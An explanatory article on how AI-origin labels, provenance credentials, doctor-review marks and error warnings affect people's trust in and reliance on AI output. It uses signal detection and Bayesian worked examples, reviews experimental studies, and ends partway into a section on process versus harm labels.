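# How verification labels and provenance badges shape reliance on AI output

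## Four kinds of label and what each one asserts

Labels on AI output are short notices about where a text, an image or a chatbot's answer came from, who has checked it, or whether it may be wrong. Technology companies, publishers and clinics add them, sometimes by choice and increasingly because the law requires it. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written texts on matters of public interest. The purpose, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, is to let people know that they are looking at AI content so that they can make informed decisions and "calibrate their trust and reliance on AI". A label might help people accept AI output when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, but it might only make them more trusting,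 or less trusting, of everything that carries it.

Suppose a health website publishes an AI-written answer to the question of what counts as a normal liver blood test. The answer lists some ranges and adds that a result inside them is normal. The site could show this text with any of four marks:

- the words "AI-generated" (an origin label)
- a badge that opens a panel with the text's signed history (a provenance credential)
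- the words "checked by a doctor" (a verification label)
- the words "may contain mistakes" (a warning label)

### What each mark claims

An "AI-generated" label makes the narrowest claim, that an AI system made or altered the text. It doesn't show how much the system wrote, what people did to the text afterwards, or whether the text is correct. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes a research group that uses a model to restructure a paper's introduction and tighten its prose, while the researchers check the facts themselves. An "AI-generated" label on that paper would look the same as one on a paper that no human had read. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes "Made with AI" labels for disclosing authorship without showing what supports a claim.

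Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50, public health is a matter of public interest, so the website must disclose its AI-written answer unless a competent person has reviewed the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. On a site that labels only what the law requires, "AI-generated" therefore also implies that the review or the responsible editor was missing. But a more cautious site may label reviewed text too, and readers can't tell from the label which kind of site they are on. The duty applies only to published text, so it doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it. The chatbot's provider must still make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI.

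A provenance credential is a claim about a record of how content was made. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops an open standard for these records, which it calls Content Credentials. Software creates the record and signs it cryptographically, so that any later change can be detected. The standard covers plain text as well as images. The *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a library on the Python software index PyPI, stores the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. A valid badge on the liver answer would mean that the record is well formed and has not been tampered with, that it belongs to this text, and that the signer is on a known list of trusted signers.

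The badge would not mean that the ranges are right. C2PA says that "provenance information alone cannot tell you whether the digital content is true". If the AI system got a range wrong and the site then signed the text, the badge would still be valid. A badge also doesn't imply a human author, since the standard has a field for recording that an AI system did the work.

"Checked by a doctor" comes closest to what the reader wants to know, but it is probably the vaguest of the four labels. It means that someone with a medical qualification looked at the text. Readers can't tell from it which doctor did so, whether the doctor compared each range with a reference or skimmed for obvious errors, or whether the site has edited the text since.

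Rules on when an organisation may drop its AI disclosure differ in what they count as review. Under existing California law, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). The clinic is exempt if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message (Future of Privacy Forum, 2024). Under the European Commission's stricter standard, someone with relevant knowledge must deliberately examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count, and a substantive AI edit after sign-off voids the exception. A reader who sees only "checked by a doctor" cannot tell which of these standards the doctor met, if either.

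"May contain mistakes" describes the system that wrote the answer. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reports that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, carry a health disclaimer that ends "AI responses may include mistakes". OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* similarly warns that ChatGPT can invent quotes and references and sound confident when it is wrong, and that users should check important information. These warnings apply to every answer, including the right ones, so users can't learn from them how often mistakes occur or whether a particular answer has one. A notice on one doubtful sentence would be more useful, because it would set that sentence apart from the rest.

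### Origin, integrity, truth and fitness for use

The reader of the liver answer has reason to care about four properties that are easy to confuse. Origin is who or what made the content, and how. Integrity is whether it has stayed unaltered since someone signed it. Truth is whether its claims are correct. Fitness for use is whether it suits the user's purpose. For any two of these properties, content can be satisfactory in one and not in the other. The Commission makes one of these distinctions when it defines deepfakes, where authenticity concerns whether content is what it purports to be in its source or creation process, and truthfulness concerns factual correctness.

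- Origin and integrity: a camera signs a photograph, someone crops it in a program that does not support Content Credentials, and a newspaper signs the cropped version. The file is intact since the newspaper's signature, but its recorded history has a gap. C2PA's answer is that the newspaper implicitly vouches for the crop, so the viewer's confidence has to rest on the newspaper. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) mentions a worse case, a device already compromised at the moment of capture. The file could then pass every integrity check with a false origin on record.
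- Origin and truth: an AI system writes a correct text. The liver ranges may be right although no human wrote them, and a human could have made up wrong ones.
- Integrity and truth: an authentic photograph of a crowded hospital corridor, taken years ago, appears under a caption about last week's outbreak. Nobody has touched a pixel.
- Origin and fitness for use: a leaflet really does come from a hospital's liver clinic, which wrote it for adults, and the person reading it wants to understand a child's test result.
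- Integrity and fitness for use: a signed treatment guideline is unaltered and ten years out of date. It works the other way round too. A translation no longer matches the signed original, and it may be the only version the patient can read.
- Truth and fitness for use: the liver question is a real case. The Independent reported that Google removed its AI Overview for this question after the Guardian found that the answer took no account of a patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age. A range can be correct for some people and still mislead others. Experts warned that severely unwell readers could take their results for normal and skip follow-up appointments.

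An origin label covers only where content came from, while a provenance credential also covers whether it has been altered. A doctor's review can check whether the content is true. Fitness for use is harder to judge because it depends on the reader, and the doctor who approved a web page has never met that person.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish the two terms in the Commission's phrase "trust and reliance", treating trust as an attitude and reliance as a behavior. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) follows Lee and See's work on automation in defining trust as the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) separates trust, a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, from reliance, which is acting on that party's advice. A reader who feels reassured by the liver answer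 trusts it, but relies on it only if they act on it, for example by cancelling a follow-up appointment.

Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure the two, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. People also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, according to Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. And someone may trust an answer but still look it up, which is why Pyae measures checking separately from trust. So a label that lowers people's trust on a questionnaire may not change what they do.

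Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Both are behaviours, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse and disuse. Ibrahim and colleagues' definition of overreliance also includes handing a task to an AI system when one should not have. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts overreliance only among people who were right before they saw the AI's wrong advice.

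The measured rate of overreliance depends on the definition used. Suppose 100 people see a wrong liver range and 50 accept it. Of the 100, 20 knew the right range beforehand, and 5 of those 20 accepted the wrong one. Overreliance is 50 in 100 on the broad definition, which counts everyone, and 5 in 20 on the narrow one, which counts only people who knew the right range. The broad definition seems more useful for labels, since most people look up a health question because they do not know the answer.

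Neither rate is enough on its own. Someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will overrely on only one answer in twenty, even if they can't spot the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Psychologists call that ability discernment and distinguish it from response bias, a general readiness to accept or reject.

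### The case for labels in five premises

The usual argument for labels is short: inform people, and they will calibrate. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. People notice the label.
2. They understand what it asserts.
3. Those who apply it do so accurately and widely.
4. What it asserts bears on whether the output is right.
5. People adjust their reliance in proportion.

Users can miss a label because of the page layout. The Irish Examiner reported that Google's health disclaimer appeared only after a user clicked "Show more", below all the extra advice and in smaller, lighter type.

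Readers can misunderstand even a large, clear label. Germani and Spitale object to treating "AI-generated" as if it meant "inaccurate". The badge can also be misread because "authentic" has several meanings. C2PA uses "authenticity" for a set of facts that software can verify as untampered, while the Commission uses it to mean that content is what it purports to be. In ordinary speech it probably means something like "real". A reader who takes the badge in that everyday sense infers more than C2PA means by it.

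Whether a label is applied depends on people and systems that the reader never sees. Platforms may ask uploaders to declare their own AI content, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes, but an uploader who means to deceive has reason not to. Automatic labelling helps, but *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that platforms still miss some of the standard signals that AI tools embed. A label's accuracy is also separate from its coverage, which is the share of items that carry the label out of all those that should. Suppose a doctor carefully checks one of a health site's fifty pages. If the site puts "checked by a doctor" on that page alone, the label is accurate but has little coverage. If the site puts it on all fifty pages, 49 of the labels are false.

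Whether a label bears on correctness comes down to whether it turns up more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{label})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{label})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

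Suppose a site's health answers are right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. If "checked by a doctor" appears on 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, right answers are three times as likely to carry it, so the odds for a marked answer rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. "May contain mistakes" appears on every answer, so it leaves the odds at 4 to 1. It can still correct someone who thought the system never erred, but it lowers that person's opinion of all the answers at once. How much "AI-generated" changes the odds depends on whether AI texts on the subject are wrong more often than human ones, which will differ between subjects and models. If the two are equally accurate, even an honest label on every AI text won't help readers judge whether a text is true, though people may want it for other reasons.

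Readers should adjust their reliance on an answer in proportion to how much its label changes the chance that it is correct. If a doctor's mark raises that chance from 80% to 92%, that justifies a modest change, such as skipping a second source when little depends on the answer. Treating the mark as a guarantee goes too far, since about one marked answer in thirteen is still wrong. A label may also have no effect on reliance, as when a patient who cannot get an appointment for three weeks acts on the answer whatever the label.

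Each premise can fail while the others hold, and partial failures compound. If 80% of readers notice a label, 80% of those understand it and 80% of those adjust as they should, only about half of all readers (0.8³ = 0.512) respond correctly, even if the label is accurate and relevant. Each failure also needs its own fix, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, if readers believe that a provenance badge means the content is true, making the badge bigger misleads more of them.

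## How to tell calibrated trust from inflated trust

Suppose a health website labels all its AI-written answers "checked by a doctor", and a survey then finds that readers' average trust has risen from 5 to 6 on a seven-point scale. The rise doesn't show that the label helped. The label may have corrected readers who were too wary of a site that was usually right, but if they already trusted the site about as much as it deserved, they now trust it too much. The average also doesn't show whether trust rose for correct answers or incorrect ones.

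### Calibration, discernment and response bias

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often the output is right. If readers are 80% sure of a set of answers and 80% of those answers are right, their trust is calibrated. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measure the mismatch by sorting answers into groups by stated confidence. They take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of half the answers and 60% sure of the other half. If 70% of the first half and 60% of the second half are right, the gaps are 20 points and 0, so the calibration error is 10 points.

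A reader can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to spot a wrong answer. This is true of someone who knows that the site is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer. The ability to tell which answers are wrong is called discernment. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI models, between knowing the average error rate and knowing which answers are errors. Steyvers and colleagues measure discernment by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which a person was more confident in the right answer. This share, known as the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment.

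A change in response bias, by contrast, moves acceptance of right and wrong answers in the same direction.

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants read a language model's answers to exam and trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, a measure of this discernment on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and said how sure it was. Both calibration and discernment improved when the researchers kept only the cases where a phrase such as "I am not sure" matched the model's internal confidence. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are old now, but the way people react to long explanations has probably changed less than the models have.

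### Measuring discernment with d′ and bias with c

Accepting an AI answer is a yes-or-no decision, so researchers can analyse it with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal against noise. Here the right answers are the signal. The method needs two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of right answers that people accept, and the false alarm rate, FA, is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Then

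$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(FA)}{2}$$

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the standard normal curve (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) with that share of the area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84.

In the model behind the formulas, each answer strikes the reader as more or less convincing, and the reader accepts it if it passes some threshold. How convincing the answers are follows one bell curve for right answers and another for wrong ones. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the curves overlap. Discernment is measured by d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the curves' centres in standard deviations. It is 0 if people accept right and wrong answers equally often. Response bias is measured by c, the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is negative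 if people lean towards accepting answers and positive if they lean towards rejecting them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to AI advice, and *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) applies them to news claims with labelled images.

Imagine that the health site tries two badges, each on every answer. Badge A is a green tick. Badge B opens the source for each claim, so that readers can compare the two. The numbers are invented:

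| | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No badge | 80% | 50% | 0.84 − 0 = 0.84 | −0.42 |
| Badge A | 90% | 67% | 1.28 − 0.44 = 0.84 | −0.86 |
| Badge B | 90% | 33% | 1.28 + 0.44 = 1.72 | −0.42 |

Both badges raise acceptance of right answers by ten points, so they would look equally good in a study that showed people only right answers. But Badge A only lowers the threshold for accepting an answer, so readers accept more right and wrong answers and are no better at telling them apart. Badge B doubles d′, which measures how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, and leaves the threshold, c, unchanged.

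Simply subtracting one acceptance rate from the other can mislead. The difference is 30 points without a badge and 23 with Badge A, which would suggest that Badge A had harmed discernment. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke warn in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* that response criteria can distort average ratings in a similar way. d′ avoids the problem only if the two bell curves have about the same width. One pair of rates can't show whether they do, which is a good reason to collect confidence ratings as well.

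A shift in c can be easy to miss. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, and some of them saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower among people who saw recommendations than among those working without AI, so they needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. In this study c measures readiness to say the theme was present, not readiness to agree with the AI. People who knew more about the task had better discernment, but their knowledge had no effect on c.

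### When accepting more means fewer mistakes

Badge A, the green tick, can reduce total mistakes even though it leads readers to accept more wrong answers. Suppose the AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right. Without a badge, readers reject 16 right answers and accept 10 wrong ones, which makes 26 mistakes. With Badge A, they reject 8 right answers and accept about 13 wrong ones, which makes about 21 mistakes, or a fifth fewer. With Badge B, the total is about 15.

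Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one. The total harm per 100 answers is then 16 + 10k without a badge and 8 + 13.4k with Badge A, so the badge helps only if k is below about 2.4. On a health site, someone who rejects a correct liver range may lose ten minutes looking it up again, while someone who accepts a wrong one may skip a follow-up appointment. That is surely more than 2.4 times as bad, so Badge A does harm overall there. For pub-quiz trivia, k might be close to 1, and the badge would then reduce total harm.

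If all mistakes count equally, accepting every answer looks better than relying on Badge A. A reader who accepted everything would make 20 mistakes instead of 35, but all 20 would be accepted errors. The total also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right only half the time, a reader using Badge A would make about 39 mistakes.

A score for "appropriate reliance" can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If most of the advice is right, following it more often is enough to raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper cautions against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help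 people tell the two apart.

Some users accept too little AI advice. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the person and the AI disagreed, people took the AI's advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of the cases where it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.43 and a c of roughly 0.63, so people were weak at telling good advice from bad and leaned heavily against accepting either. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and unaided people 51%. Following the AI more often would have made those people more accurate, so Badge A would have been a good label for them. Lowering the threshold for accepting advice produces inflated trust only when it leads people to rely on the AI more than its accuracy warrants.

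*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure the two problems separately. The method uses only cases where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, and starts from the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best possible use of both. Suppose that score is 90 points, and real participants score 78 while following the AI in 30% of disagreements. The next step is to calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if they also had to follow the AI in exactly 30% of disagreements but could choose which ones. If that is 87, participants lose 3 points by following the AI at the wrong rate and 9 by following it on the wrong occasions. A label like Badge A addresses only the 3-point loss.

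Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoffs because following the AI too often or too rarely doesn't always matter. If the person and the AI are equally uninformed, for example, it makes no difference how often the person follows the AI.

### How far a label should move a reader

By Bayes' theorem, a label should multiply a reader's odds that an answer is right by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the label appears on right answers as on wrong ones. If a doctor's mark appears on 90% of a site's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, the ratio is 3, so a reader who put the odds at 4 to 1 (80%) before seeing the mark should put them at 12 to 1 (about 92%) afterward.

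Researchers can ask readers how likely an answer is to be correct before and after they see the label, then compare the change in odds with the label's likelihood ratio (LR). A reader who goes from 80% to 98% has inflated trust, because their odds rose from 4:1 to 49:1, a factor of about 12, when the label justified a factor of 3. A reader who goes from 50% to 75% has moved by the right factor but still trusts the answer too little, because they started out too sceptical of the site. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish wrong beliefs about an AI's general accuracy from poor use of the information on a particular case. The two problems need different fixes, since publishing the site's accuracy could help the sceptic but not someone who treats a doctor's mark as a guarantee.

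The absence of a label also has a likelihood ratio. On the same site, 10% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones lack the doctor's mark, so the likelihood ratio is 1/7. The odds that an unmarked answer is right are therefore 4 to 7, or a probability of about 36%.

Whether a reader should accept an answer at these odds again depends on k. Accepting a wrong answer is k times as bad as rejecting a right one, so accepting is the better choice when the odds that the answer is right are higher than k. With k at 10, the reader should reject an answer at 4 to 1 and accept one at 12 to 1. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) applies similar reasoning to alarms, where an alert should make people more ready to conclude that something is there. So being more ready to accept labelled answers isn't a fault in itself, if the label is informative.

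Even the green tick can improve discernment if it appears more often on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose the site puts Badge A on 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and readers accept badged answers at Badge A's rates and the others at the no-badge rates. Across the site, they now accept 89% of right answers (0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80%) and 55% of wrong ones (0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 50%), which raises d′ from 0.84 to about 1.10. This gain comes from where the site placed the badges, since readers are no better at judging an answer from its text.

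### Asking for the answer twice

A high acceptance rate does not show that the AI changed anyone's mind, since readers may have thought the same thing already. The usual solution is to have people answer alone, show them the AI's answer and let them answer again. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure of this kind, and so did Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, who wanted participants to engage with each question before seeing advice. Four outcomes matter most:

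| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Researchers turn these into two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the AI's answer among those who were wrong when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep their own answer among those who were right when the AI was wrong. If 30 out of 40 people switch to the AI's right answer and 35 out of 50 keep their own right answer, the rates are 75% and 70%. Relative AI reliance is a hit rate, and 100% minus relative self-reliance is a false alarm rate, so the same formulas apply and give a d′ of about 1.2 in this example.

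The table omits cases where a person's first answer already matches the AI's. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that these cases don't show whether the person relied on the AI. In *Why not both?* (2023), participants rated their reliance below 3 out of 7 in 29% of the trials where they and the model agreed, which suggests they mostly followed their own judgement in those trials.

If research on labels leaves these cases out, it can miss harm the labels cause. Suppose a reader vaguely remembers the wrong normal range for a liver test, the AI gives the same wrong range, and a "checked by a doctor" label makes the reader sure of it. The two rates don't capture this change, but asking for a confidence rating with each answer would.

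Asking for a first answer may also change how people behave. It makes them think about the question before they see the AI's answer, and some will probably be reluctant to change their own. Most people who look up a liver range haven't already given an answer, so I expect two-stage studies to understate overreliance among these readers, though it is hard to guess by how much.

### What trust ratings leave out

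Asking people how much they trust or rely on a system is easier than measuring their behaviour, and the ratings are somewhat informative. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on the AI more did tend to follow its advice more often. But the correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

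People sometimes rely more on the source they rate as less trustworthy. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, partly because of social barriers to approaching an expert. A label that raised their trust in the experts might not have led more of them to consult one.

A single trust rating for a whole system can't show whether people trust its right answers more than its wrong ones, even if the rating predicts their behaviour perfectly. Raees and Papangelis note that people may express high trust in a system just because it agrees with them. Steyvers and colleagues asked people for the probability that each answer was correct. This is still self-report, but it lets researchers calculate both calibration and discernment.

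### The smallest test that can separate the two

A study of a label has to include both right and wrong answers. In *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) recommend the same for misinformation research, favouring designs that measure how well people tell true content from false. Suppose a study shows people only wrong answers and finds that a warning cuts acceptance from 50% to 33%, the same improvement as with Badge B. If the warning also cuts acceptance of right answers from 80% to 66%, d′ has barely changed and people have only become more suspicious. Higham and colleagues make this objection to tests that measure only how well people spot misinformation.

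The minimum is therefore a design with four cells:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No label | H without the label | FA without the label |
| Label | H with the label | FA with the label |

Each row gives a d′ and a c. A higher d′ in the bottom row than in the top row means that the label improved discernment, and a lower c means that it made people more willing to accept AI output. Both formulas need the false alarm rate, which comes from the right-hand column, and the top row is the baseline for measuring the label's effect.

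Both rows should use the same answers, and people should be randomly assigned to see the label or not. Otherwise the wrong answers in one row might be easier to spot. There also have to be enough wrong answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a realistic set of 20 contains about one error, so researchers will usually want to include more and then weight the results by the AI's real accuracy. This fix is imperfect because people who see many errors may become warier. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains why they should, since the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, as well as on costs and benefits. The d′ measured in such a study will probably carry over to real use better than the c.

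If, in the experiment, the label is equally common on right and wrong answers, its likelihood ratio is 1. The four cells then show how people react to the label, but not how much it would help on a site that places it selectively. To estimate that, researchers can weight the four rates by how often the real label appears on right and wrong answers, as in the example of the selectively placed tick. This calculation assumes people treat an unlabelled answer the same way whether or not the answers around it have labels. To check this, a study needs a third group that sees labels on only some answers.

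## What an "AI-generated" label does to the content that carries it

An "AI-generated" label could help readers judge accuracy in two ways. If AI content on a subject is wrong more often than human content, the label is a reason to doubt the labelled content. The label might also make people read more carefully and catch more errors, which is a common argument for labelling laws. Experiments so far give little support to this second idea. People usually believe labelled content slightly less whether or not it is true, and in one study the label made false posts more believable.

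Besides discernment, these studies examine belief and persuasion. Belief is how accurate or credible people think an item is. Persuasion is how much the item changes their opinion about something else, such as a policy. A label may make an article about a new tax seem slightly less accurate to readers but leave them as supportive of the tax as they would have been without the label.

### The same label on true and false items

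For *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed nearly 2,000 Americans 16 headlines each in late summer 2023. Half the stories were true and half false, and every story had one headline written by a human and one by ChatGPT. Depending on the group, the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" appeared on no headlines, all the AI headlines, half of the AI headlines, or half of both the AI and human headlines.

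Without labels, people rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale. They also rated ChatGPT's headlines 0.23 points more accurate than the human versions. Labelling the AI headlines cut their perceived accuracy by 0.21 points, about a sixth of the gap between true and false headlines, and the drop was similar for both. People also rated human headlines less accurate when they wrongly carried the label, and this drop tended to be larger for true headlines.

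Another group saw the label "False" on all the false headlines. The label cut those headlines' perceived accuracy by 0.58 points and had no significant effect on the unlabelled true ones, so the gap between true and false headlines grew from about 1.3 points to about 1.9. The gap grew because "False" appeared only on false headlines, whereas the AI label was equally common on true and false ones. In a feed where AI headlines were wrong more often than others, the AI label would also widen the gap, but probably not by much. Its effect, averaged over accuracy and willingness to share, was 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for "False".

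In a Chinese experiment reported in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4 write eight posts in the style of Weibo, a social network similar to X. Four were accurate, and four repeated rumours about food safety or disease prevention that experts had debunked. In spring 2024, 433 people rated the credibility of all eight on a five-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned whether each post had a red line at the top that read "Attention: The content was detected as being generated by AI".

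The table gives the credibility of each kind of post, calculated from the paper's regression, in points above the unlabelled false posts:

| | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posts | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| False posts | 0 | 0.71 |

The label lowered the credibility of accurate posts by 0.21 points and raised that of false ones by 0.71. Without labels, accurate posts were rated 0.84 points more credible than false ones, but with labels the false posts were rated about 0.09 points higher, which is within the margin of error. Taken at face value, these results mean that people could no longer tell true posts from false ones when both were labelled.

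This result calls for caution, though, because the study used only four false posts, and one or two odd ones could produce it. Among participants with average attitudes to AI, the label raised the credibility of the two false food posts by 1.05 points, which implies a rise of only about 0.4 for the two on disease. It is also puzzling that the unlabelled accurate and false posts were only 0.84 points apart in the main study, because Lin and Zhang had used a pretest to choose accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false ones that averaged no more than 2.5, a gap of at least one point. They checked whether particular posts were driving the result and found no significant sign of it, but they acknowledge that the check had little statistical power with only eight posts. The finding needs repeating with dozens of posts.

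Two experiments with other AI cues also found no improvement in discernment. In *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment with 897 Canadian adults tested short videos about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call news false, but a signal detection analysis found no improvement in telling real news from fake. In *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias*, Manghi gave people an incentive to sort true news from false and found no significant difference in average accuracy when they also saw an explicit AI probability signal. This is weaker evidence about the signal itself because the phases of the experiment also differed in who had written the news.

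### Lower belief without less persuasion

The best sample for studying the label's effect on belief comes from Britain. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 people from a panel recruited by randomly sampling postal addresses, whereas most of these experiments use volunteers from online panels. In mid-2024, all participants read an article about universal basic income on a page that resembled BBC News. For about half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence attributing the report to ChatGPT.

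The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, or about 4% of the scale's range. Interest in the policy fell by about 3% of its range. Support for the policy and people's general concern about misinformation online did not change measurably.

The study's design can't show that the label has no effect on persuasion. Wang and colleagues measured support only after people had read the article, and they had no comparison group that read nothing, so we can't tell whether the article persuaded anyone. If it didn't, there was no persuasion for the label to reduce. Many people also have settled political views on basic income.

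Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) solved both problems in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. In July 2024, they surveyed 1,601 Americans about four less familiar policies, such as importing drugs and paying college athletes. Participants rated their support for one assigned policy on a 0–100 scale before and after reading a message written by GPT-4o. Everyone assigned the same policy read the same message, but the survey attributed it to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert, or to nobody.

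The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Support in the AI-label group was 0.11 points higher than in the unlabelled group (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96) and 1.04 points lower than in the human-label group (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80). Neither difference was significant. Inattention can't explain this, since 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed an AI had written the message.

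This null result rules out the AI label cancelling most of the message's persuasive effect, but not a smaller reduction. The intervals are consistent with the label removing up to about 18% of the effect compared with no label, or up to about 30% compared with the human label. Among older participants, the message was 3.13 points less persuasive with the AI label than with the human one.

Gallegos and colleagues also found no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was, which seems to conflict with the British result. The wording may explain part of the difference. An "expert AI model trained in U.S. policy" sounds more reliable than plain ChatGPT, and the word "expert" may have offset any distrust that "AI" caused. Participants on Prolific, the online panel used in the American study, are also relatively familiar with AI-generated text. The British study also had more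 than twice as many participants, so it could detect a smaller effect.

Other evidence on persuasion is mixed. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for it. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 people. AI and human communicators were about equally good at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's stated intentions. Because the communicators may also have differed in what they said, this is only indirect evidence about labels.

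None of this shows whether a label protects people from a false message. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages before anyone read them, so the persuasion they measured was not obviously bad. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* comes closer to testing this, and found that misleading information about trickle-down economics influenced people whether the researchers attributed it to a human or an AI.

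A label can also reduce a message's credibility when the message is right. *The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,500 people in which readers who were told at the start that AI had produced a public health message found it less credible and retained 17% less of the information. But people who found out only afterwards lost substantial trust in the source. A health agency that uses AI may therefore do better to disclose it, even if people learn a little less from its leaflets.

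### Labels about process and labels about harm

A process label describes how content was made, while a harm label warns that it may mislead people. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share the post or engage with it in other ways, then, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed its main claim.

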